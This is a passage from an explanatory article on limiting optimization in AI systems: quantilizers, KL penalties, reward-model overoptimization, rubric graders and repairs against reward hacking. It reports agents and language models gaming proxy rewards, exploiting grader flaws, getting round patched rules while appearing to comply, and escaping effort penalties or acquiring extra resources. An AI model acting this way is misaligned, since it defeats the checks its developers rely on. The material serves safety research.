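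*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. A shopper could ask for ten pieces of fruit, any mix of oranges and apples, at no more than one euro each. The agent then has to make the average number of oranges, number of apples and total cost together meet these conditions. The designers can also set a minimum probability for events they want and a maximum for events they don't. The calculations stay manageable as the number of quantities grows, although only experiments and a conjecture support this for one step, finding a suitable set of reference policies.

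These agents have less reason to strip resources from every feature that U leaves out, as the optimizer does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because they gain nothing by taking more once they reach their aspiration. But nothing protects the missing features, and an agent can meet its aspiration on average while causing terrible outcomes. In the project's own example, an agent tasked with restoring the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average.

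The project relies on the fact that many policies usually meet an aspiration, or target, whereas only one or a few maximize a score. The agent can therefore use other criteria to choose a safe policy from the many that meet the aspiration. Simple criteria worked poorly. In one test case, an agent must end a week with 14 apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. One rule keeps the agent's aspiration near the middle of what is still achievable, and another keeps each day's change small.

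| Apples harvested on day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration near the middle | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small daily change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Both rules should have prevented extreme actions, but the first makes the agent rush and the second makes it procrastinate. Combining them still gives six apples on the first day. The project's researchers attribute these failures to the rules looking only one step ahead, and have since studied farsighted criteria such as the *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from its current position if it tried. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any such measure, because that would again optimize an imperfect proxy. They suggest favouring safer actions while keeping some randomness.

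The design also depends on assumptions that may be hard to meet. The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. The project also requires people to write the decision algorithm by hand instead of letting training produce it, which rules out building the agent as a single large neural network. Like a satisficer, the agent could still fulfil its aspiration by causing another agent to maximize. The project recognizes that preventing this requires a further rule, but leaves that rule outside its scope.

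### Charging for time and thought

Another approach keeps the maximizer but makes effort expensive. A 2019 proposal on LessWrong lets the agent choose how long to work, T, and has it maximize

U(T) − λT

where U(T) is the score at the moment it stops and λ is the charge per unit of time. U must have an upper limit. Suppose U is the probability that the car is pink, each hour of work halves the remaining chance of failure, and λ is 0.01 per hour. The sixth hour raises U by 0.016, which is worth the charge, but the seventh would add only 0.008. The agent stops after six hours with a 98.4 percent chance of success. It can never gain by working for more than 100 hours, because U cannot rise by more than 1.

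The penalty limits how long the agent works, but within that time it still searches for the best plan, and the pressure to finish may make the plan worse. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) mentions an agent that breaks furniture because it is rewarded for crossing a room quickly. The agent also has no reason to care what happens after time T. Passing the work to a helper does not avoid the penalty, which counts time no matter who does the work, but the helper can keep working after T without adding to it. The proposal suggests an extra reward if the agent and all its helpers are off by time T. Deciding whether they are off would take human judgement, because the proposal has no good objective definition.

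Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, examines penalizing an agent for thinking. In one example, a machine prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1, and a player can buy any number of tickets and cash in the best one. If the best so far is m, another ticket beats it with probability 1 − m, and by (1 − m)/2 on average when it does, so buying it is worth (1 − m)²/2. The player should stop once that is less than the price c, which happens when m reaches 1 − √(2c). At a price of 2 percent of the top prize, the player stops at 0.8, after about five tickets. At 0.005 percent, the player stops at 0.99, after about a hundred.

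So a maximizer that is penalized for each option it considers behaves like a satisficer, and the size of the penalty sets the threshold. The player who stops at 0.8 ends up with a random ticket from the top 20 percent, just as a 20 percent quantilizer would. For an agent, the tickets are possible plans, and the analogy with a quantilizer holds only if the agent draws its plans at random from a safe distribution. Kinniment cautions that real agents face a much messier choice about when to stop thinking.

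The obvious way for an agent to escape the penalty is to do its thinking somewhere the penalty does not cover. Kinniment hopes the penalty will partly prevent this, because an agent that takes the first good enough plan is less likely to find the escape. But if the agent does escape, it goes back to full maximization at the next step. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping at each decision, there is a 63 percent chance that it has escaped after 1,000 decisions and an over 99 percent chance after 5,000. Each partial escape could also weaken the penalty and make the next more likely, so the agent's behaviour might change abruptly. Kinniment does not expect a simple version of the penalty to produce stable mild optimization.

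### Limiting what the system can do

The simplest limit on optimization is a lack of ability. Taylor and colleagues observed in 2016 that many AI systems were mild optimizers only because they lacked resources and capabilities. Game designers deliberately limit how many moves ahead a computer opponent searches, because a chess program at full strength is no fun to play against. Stopping a model's training early is a related method.

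Limiting how much a system searches guarantees little unless it only samples from a safe base distribution. If the system is good at thinking of clever options, the number it considers is a poor measure of how much it optimizes, and a more capable system can achieve more with the same computing budget.

The cap also fails if the system can get more resources, for example by modifying itself or running calculations on other computers. Taylor and colleagues therefore think it is important to remove any incentive to do so. Developers could then raise the system's capabilities until its results were good enough, without worrying that it would use them to acquire more resources.

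### Staying close to approved examples

A conservative agent limits how unusual its actions and results are. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the idea with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to some category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes 9^999, which is very different from the examples. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer numbers. A list of the four numbers is the most cautious rule, but it would never allow anything new.

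If someone shows an AI five burritos and five other objects and asks it to make a burrito, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poison unless one of the other objects was a poisoned burrito. Even then, the AI might learn to avoid only that poison. A conservative rule would exclude poisoned burritos because none of the five examples contained poison, so nobody has to list every poison in advance. The rule has to apply to the burritos themselves and not to their pictures, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

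The agent's plans can be conservative in the same way. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients and cook them, even if assembling one with tiny machines scored higher. If it found no good ordinary plan, it could flag the unusual step and ask a person. But nobody has an exact definition of "conservative", and Arbital's article warns that a powerful optimizer would look for loopholes in any definition.

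Some methods for making an agent optimize less have proven guarantees. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealized agent that learns alongside a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent considers many possible models of the world and judges how well it would do by the worst case among the plausible ones. If following the mentor looks better than that, it lets the mentor decide. In the long run, the agent does at least about as well as the mentor, and with high probability it avoids causing events that have never happened before. The exact method takes far too much computation to run, and any practical approximation may lose these guarantees.

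*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies pessimism to a more common method, which penalizes an agent for its KL divergence from a model that imitates a trusted person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action. An imitator trained on 1,000 of the person's decisions can't rule this out, and might give the action a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that always takes the action then has a KL divergence of only about 10 bits from the imitator, although its divergence from the real person is infinite. The penalty rules out an action if it is certain that the person would never take it, but the aim is to rule out any action that the person might never take.

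The paper proposes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any of its plausible models of the person, so an action has zero probability if any one of those models gives it zero. With suitable settings, a penalty based on this imitator is at least as strong as one based on the real person. But the plausible models may disagree so much that hardly any action is left, and the agent then has to ask for help. It may need human oversight indefinitely.

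### Mild optimization and low impact

*Low-impact* designs, which try to keep an AI's side effects small, are easy to confuse with mild optimization, but a low-impact agent may still be a maximizer. If U includes a penalty for impact, such an agent tries as hard as it can to push the penalty towards zero, which gives it a strong incentive to exploit any flaw in how the designers measure impact.

Taylor and colleagues describe one such flaw in an impact measure suggested by Armstrong and a colleague, which compares the world after the AI acts with the world if it had done nothing. Suppose the AI has to build a house. Living in it would affect the owner's career and the local economy, which counts as impact, so the AI might get a better score by building the house and then preventing the owner from entering it. An agent that settled for a fairly low impact would have less reason to do this.

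Mild optimization does not ensure low impact. An agent that accepts the first easy plan might choose one with enormous effects. If the task is to paint a car pink, for example, releasing a machine that copies itself and paints everything pink could take less effort than finding a brush.

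## Does limiting optimization work in trained models?

Chatbot developers have limited optimization for years, mostly with one method. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer a rater will prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for the KL divergence between the model in training and the model they started from. The reward model's score is the proxy U, the starting model is the base distribution, and the penalty is the limit.

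### The rise and fall of the true score

Testing whether the limit works requires measuring V, and having people rate enough answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and used them as proxies.

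They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the language model itself, a little at a time. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose average gold score is set at zero, they fitted these curves:

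best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the model improves at first, and β how strongly it then declines. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, and is back at zero at 25 nats. (These papers measure KL in nats, each about 1.44 bits.) The gain always falls to zero at four times the KL of the peak in the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times in the reinforcement learning formula. Beyond that, the model is worse than it was before optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fit when they extended the data to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

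Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and it shrank smoothly enough with size to predict the peak for a reward model of a given size. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

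One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge.

The gold model stands in for people and has faults of its own, as the pothole illustrates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want. They also caution that their models, from the GPT-3 family, were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

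The decline also occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality and found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

### What the KL penalty improved

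A KL penalty could help by stopping the model before its gold score declines, or by steering it to better answers at the same distance from where it started. Gao and colleagues found only the first effect. When they varied the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A stronger penalty made the model settle earlier on the same curve, so it worked like stopping training early.

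The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but it did not improve the true score, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also noticed that their training algorithm, which limits how far the model can move in each update, seemed to cause less decline than an explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

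They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same decline. A change unrelated to the reward still adds to the KL, while a small, well-aimed change can transform a model's behaviour and add very little. A KL budget that is safe for one method may therefore be wasteful or dangerous for another.

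### When to stop

If the penalty amounts to early stopping, someone has to know when to stop. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using simulated worlds small enough to solve exactly, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. For each world they drew a true reward function at random, along with proxies that ranged from very similar to very different. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased.

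They explain this geometrically. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. Optimizing the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which at first also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face towards higher proxy reward, and this new direction may reduce the true reward.

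This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designers know that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. Sliding along a face can then lower the true reward only if the path has turned more than 90 degrees minus θ away from the proxy's direction. The designers can detect such a turn without knowing the true reward, because the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance. If θ is 30 degrees, they should stop as soon as the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate.

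The rule prevented the decline in every case, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the kind and size of the world. It stops as soon as *some* possible true reward would fall, even if most would keep rising, and in about four cases out of five there was no decline to prevent. The loss was smaller when θ was small. If the designers underestimate θ, the result can be as bad as without stopping.

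For language models, the right stopping point depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. They treat the true worth of answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let p be the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

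σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The K comes from the budget, because moving K nats from the base distribution can raise the average of a bell curve by at most σ√(2K). The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

Raising the budget far above log(pM) therefore adds no gain, and the useful budget grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 1 percent, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of 8.7 nats and a gain of at most 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons support a budget of 11 nats and a gain of at most 4.7σ.

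Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest proxy, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). Growth in proportion to M (0.571) or to its square root (0.803) fitted badly. Growth in proportion to log M fitted nearly as well as the best fit (0.990), so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

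Developers can make only limited use of this result, because Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score, which developers don't have. Their theoretical model also explains only why the gains run out. In the model, a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data leads to a plateau, never a decline, so the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from something else, such as proxies that are overconfident about unfamiliar answers.

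### Why a limit on the average is weaker than a quantilizer's

A limit on KL divergence restrains only an average, so a few options can still become enormously likelier. A 1 percent quantilizer, whose KL divergence is 4.6 nats, never raises a one-in-a-million event above one in 10,000. Another policy with the same KL can give that event a probability of 38 percent. To do so, it takes the disastrous action 38 percent of the time and copies the base distribution otherwise. The KL divergence is then

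0.38 · ln(0.38 / 0.000001) + 0.62 · ln(0.62) ≈ 4.6

The table gives the highest possible probability under each limit. The middle column uses *chi-squared divergence* (χ²), which averages how many times likelier each option has become, rather than the logarithm of that number, and then subtracts one. A 1 percent quantilizer has a χ² of 99.

| Probability under the base distribution | 1% quantilizer | χ² of at most 99 | KL of at most 4.6 nats |
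|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

Making the event a thousand times rarer makes the quantilizer a thousand times safer, but it makes a KL limit hardly any safer. Keeping the probability of the one-in-a-million event to one in 10,000 would require a KL limit of about 0.0004 nats, which leaves almost no room to improve anything.

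These are the worst cases each limit permits. Whether an optimizer reaches them depends on how high the disastrous action scores. Suppose the scores of ordinary actions follow a bell curve and the one-in-a-million disastrous action scores 3 standard deviations above average. The policy with the highest average score under a KL limit of 4.6 nats then picks that action 0.009 percent of the time, about as often as the quantilizer. If the action scores 5 standard deviations above average, the policy picks it 3 percent of the time, and at 10 standard deviations, 33 percent. The quantilizer stays at 0.01 percent throughout because it uses scores only to rank the actions. Under a KL limit, a single very large error in the proxy can therefore shift much of the policy's probability to one action.

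Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy has a heavy tail, any KL limit, however small, allows a policy with an arbitrarily high average proxy score. For example, suppose that under the base distribution a score above t has probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion times and average 1,500. A policy that gets such scores 1 percent of the time raises its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 times gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If V has a light tail, such a policy is worth no more than the base model despite its high proxy score, because it hardly ever does anything different.

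Capping the KL at a fixed value does not solve this. Kwa and colleagues expect that once most of the score comes from exploiting errors, the optimizer can gain more by making the exploits more extreme and offset the added KL by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall. Putting an upper bound on the reward would prevent this failure, but it can introduce other errors. Clipping a trading agent's reward, for instance, can give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward, which leaves the agent no incentive to avoid the ruinous one.

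They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that would get very high scores from the larger model. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

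This is reassuring about tails, but it doesn't explain why harder optimization stopped helping in Gao's experiments. If errors are light-tailed and independent of V, it should keep helping. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on V, so that answers that exploit the reward model also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

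### An agent that learned to say nothing

In practice the base distribution is usually a model that imitates people, so a limit that keeps an agent close to the model may not keep it close to the people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* analyses an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how a trusted person behaves and gives simpler ones more weight. Adding a clause such as "but after the first snowfall in July, maximize reward" to any of these hypotheses produces another that makes the same predictions until it snows in July, so no amount of data from before then can separate the two.

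The imitator therefore gives the second version a weight, relative to the original, that depends only on how much longer its description is. If the clause takes 20 bits to write, that weight is about one in a million. Once the unusual event happens, an agent can switch to maximizing reward and add only about 20 bits of KL divergence in total, however long it continues. More training data rules out the simplest such events, but the safe KL budget hardly grows, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

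No real system is an ideal imitator, so Michael Cohen of Berkeley and his colleagues looked for a similar pattern in a language model. They used Mixtral, a publicly available model, to play a student in a conversation, and trained an agent to play the teacher. A separate program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation was capped at either 10 or 20 nats. The researchers had first tried the usual penalty on KL divergence instead of a cap. With a weak penalty, the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, and with a penalty strong enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing.

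With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student tended to reply with an empty message too, which the scoring program rated as neutral, earning 0.5 per exchange. The agent used most of its budget in the first few messages, after which silence was the natural continuation and used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time.

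A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model that imitates them. The effect did not weaken in longer conversations with the same total budget. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers track the total KL divergence rather than the amount per word.

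A quantilizer with the same budget would not have been much safer. Its q would be one in 22,000, so if the base model falls silent about that often, the quantilizer could choose silence every time. The problem came from combining a large budget with a base distribution that did not match the people it imitated. Limiting *total variation*, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, is worse than limiting KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under this limit increases the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even when the base distribution perfectly copies the trusted person.

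A tight KL limit also doesn't ensure subtle changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models, and models under tighter KL limits, relied more on simple features such as answer length. Exploiting simple features takes only a small change to the model, so a model under a tight limit may exploit them first.

### Limiting which states an agent reaches

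Limiting an agent's actions one at a time can miss a danger that builds up over many steps. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan describe a program that doses insulin for diabetics, with a proxy that puts too much weight on cost. If the program gives slightly less insulin than usual each time, its actions stay close to the base policy, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how often the agent reaches each state and what it does there, as Kosoy's quantilal policies also do.

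They measure the difference with χ² and prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between U and V over what the base policy does, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in U − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. The guaranteed gain is 0.40 when choosing from the top half, 0.59 from the top 20 percent, and only 0.18 from the top 5 percent. At the top 1 percent it is negative. If r is 0.99, the guaranteed gain from the top 1 percent is 1.27. The designers need to know r, so they have to measure V on a sample of ordinary behaviour, which is much easier than measuring it on the strange behaviour that an optimizer might find.

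They trained agents in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was shorter commutes. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy ignored the political damage some decisions cause. The third setting was the insulin task, and the fourth was a small grid in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler so that all its tomatoes look watered. The fifth was a chatbot, with a large reward model as V and a smaller one as U. The table gives the true reward; higher is better.

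| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

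Without a limit, every agent ended up worse than its base policy, and the traffic agent ended up about 25 times worse. Cars trained without the limit blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved faster while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The KL limit on actions prevented these failures, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks it did not improve on the base policy by more than the variation between runs.

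The limit on states recovered about 86 percent of the possible improvement in the insulin task but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. A limit keeps an agent from exploiting a bad proxy, but it can't supply what the proxy leaves out. In the chatbot setting, limiting states and limiting actions are equivalent because the agent writes only one answer. The small advantage of the limit on states there comes from using χ² instead of KL.

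These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the strength that gave the best true reward, which designers could not know. Limits on states worked well over a wider range of strengths, though, so a designer who had to guess the strength would be less likely to choose a bad one. Limiting states also requires a second neural network to estimate how far the agent's states differ from the base policy's. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the "true" reward because even their large reward model became exploitable under enough optimization, a weakness that Gao's pothole also suggests.

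### Selecting from a safe distribution

The most direct test of quantilizers comes from Carey, who altered three standard test environments so that the reward the agent observed differed from the true one and could be gamed. The environments were Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill; Hopper, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop; and Video Pinball, an Atari game. In all three, the quantilizer avoided gaming the observed reward and earned more true reward than either an ordinary reinforcement learning agent or one that only imitated demonstrations. Much of this success was due to the demonstrations. In games like these, it is easy to collect examples of decent play that do not exploit the flaw, which gives the quantilizer a good base distribution to select from.

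Best-of-n sampling is closely related to quantilization, with the language model as the base distribution, and has the same kind of bound on hidden harm. The bound loosens as n grows, so it doesn't prevent a decline in average quality, as Gao's experiments showed.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a softer version. The language model again writes n answers, but the system picks one at random, with odds that increase exponentially with the proxy score. A parameter λ sets how steeply the odds increase, and when λ is near zero, all n answers are about equally likely. Developers can therefore limit the selection by lowering either λ or n. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens once stronger selection starts to lower the true reward while still raising the proxy score and the KL divergence.

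*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall without a gold model. It uses GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with known answers, so V is whether the answer is right. With ordinary best-of-n selection, accuracy rose with n at first and then fell. The paper's remedy is to train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If the prediction for an answer is poor, the answer is probably atypical, so the system lowers its score before choosing. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as n grew.

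The correction limits optimization more selectively than a smaller n would, since it penalizes only unfamiliar answers. According to the paper, earlier methods that favor typical answers reject good ones that are only slightly unusual. But the correction doesn't penalize wrong answers that look ordinary, so it protects against extremal failures without fixing the reward model's mistakes on ordinary answers.

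## Do better targets hold up in trained models?

Limiting optimization does not correct the errors in a proxy. Developers have also tried to correct them, and the benefit depends on whether they end up with a better proxy or an exact target.

Suppose a system writes candidate proofs until a grader accepts one. The grader accepts every correct proof and some wrong ones. The table gives the chance that an accepted proof is correct.

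| Share of candidates that are correct | Grader passes 1 wrong proof in 1,000 | Grader passes 1 in 100,000 | Grader passes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 91% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 100% |

Harder problems require a longer search, which puts more optimization pressure on the grader. If the grader becomes 100 times less likely to pass a wrong proof, the same failure appears on problems that are 100 times harder. Only a grader that never passes a wrong proof is unaffected by the length of the search.

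### Stronger graders

Larger reward models postponed the decline in Gao's experiments, and recent work has found a similar effect with a newer kind of grader. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as giving medical advice, developers often write a list of criteria for each question. A second language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

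Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model against a weak grader and a strong one. On medical questions, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading AI models on 83 percent of criteria, and the strong one on 92 percent. At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader newly credited the trained model with meeting, and counted how many of these credits the whole panel rejected.

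With the weak grader, the wrong share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 percent on science questions, with no upward trend. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

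With the strong grader, the decline did not appear before the experiment ended, though it might still appear in a much longer run. The target was still inexact. The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. A better grader of this sort apparently makes fewer mistakes of each kind without eliminating any kind.

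Even a grader that applied every criterion correctly would miss what the criteria leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong AI judges to compare the model trained with the strong grader against the model before training, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports the results. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions, but judges not using them preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. Without the criteria, judges rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less concise, less accurate and worse overall.

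About 90 percent of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should include, and very little to things it should avoid. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which improving the features a proxy counts worsens the ones it leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlational evidence for that explanation, but if it is right, no improvement in the grader would help, because the problem is in the list of criteria.

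### Changing the criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the criteria harder to exploit without improving the grader. At each training step they ignored a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria, so the model could not rely on any single criterion. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge not used in training scored the model's answers to unfamiliar questions.

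When the researchers used all the criteria on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept climbing to 72 percent. The decline was steeper on science questions. A fixed bias in either judge cannot explain this divergence, because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a grader that is too generous by the same amount on every answer still ranks the answers correctly.

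| Criteria ignored at each step | Peak score, science | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

All three science runs peaked near step 200, so ignoring criteria did not postpone the fall, though it did make it shallower. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5, higher than every late average in the table. A developer would need the stronger judge to find that peak, and that judge cost 20 times as much as the training grader.

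Mahmoud and colleagues found an easier way to tell when to stop training. They had the model write answers given the criteria, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. That likelihood rises while the model is learning to meet the criteria. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end of training.

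Another approach is to retrain the reward model on new human feedback as the trained model changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before. It also reports that graders with more capacity to reason are not always more robust. None of these studies found a grader, or a way of using one, that removed the problem.

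### Closing known flaws

When developers see a model gaming its reward, they can fix the flaw it exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the scoring rule from flaws in the model's environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Developers have to rewrite the rule in the first case and close the loophole in the second.

Tightening an AI agent's environment can greatly reduce gaming with little effect on how often the agent succeeds. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested a range of agents on tasks that they could either do properly or game. After the researchers tightened the test environment, the rate of gaming fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate went from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

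*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) puts models in simulated systems of rules, trains them to score highly, and adds a new rule whenever they find a loophole. Over 100 rounds in five such systems, the number of loopholes kept growing. Many of the new rules banned the visible form of an exploit but not the mechanism behind it, and the models' later answers often used the same mechanism while appearing to comply.

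The two results are compatible. The benchmark tested finished models, which had no chance to train against the tighter environment, while the simulations kept optimizing against each repair. Those repairs also mostly left the scoring rule unchanged, and the paper concludes that gaming persists until someone repairs the rule itself. A developer who trains a model for months is in a situation closer to the simulations. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on training a model partly on coding tasks, describes working on that assumption. The team closed the leaks it knew of before training and kept auditing for new ones throughout.

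Developers have to notice a flaw before they can repair it, and flaws are hard to notice when a grader has many biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a grader so that they can observe when a model starts to exploit each one.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that collects human preferences between examples of behaviour, corrects the reward until it agrees with them, optimizes again, and repeats. Under its assumptions, the paper proves that once a further repair no longer changes the agent's policy, that policy is at least as good as a trusted reference policy, and the repaired reward and the true reward rank the two policies consistently. This guarantee covers only those two policies, whereas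 Wentworth's true names have to hold for every option, but it gives developers a definite point at which to stop repairing.

### Proof checkers

Some targets in mathematics are much closer to exact. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows logically from earlier steps. If the kernel works correctly, it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

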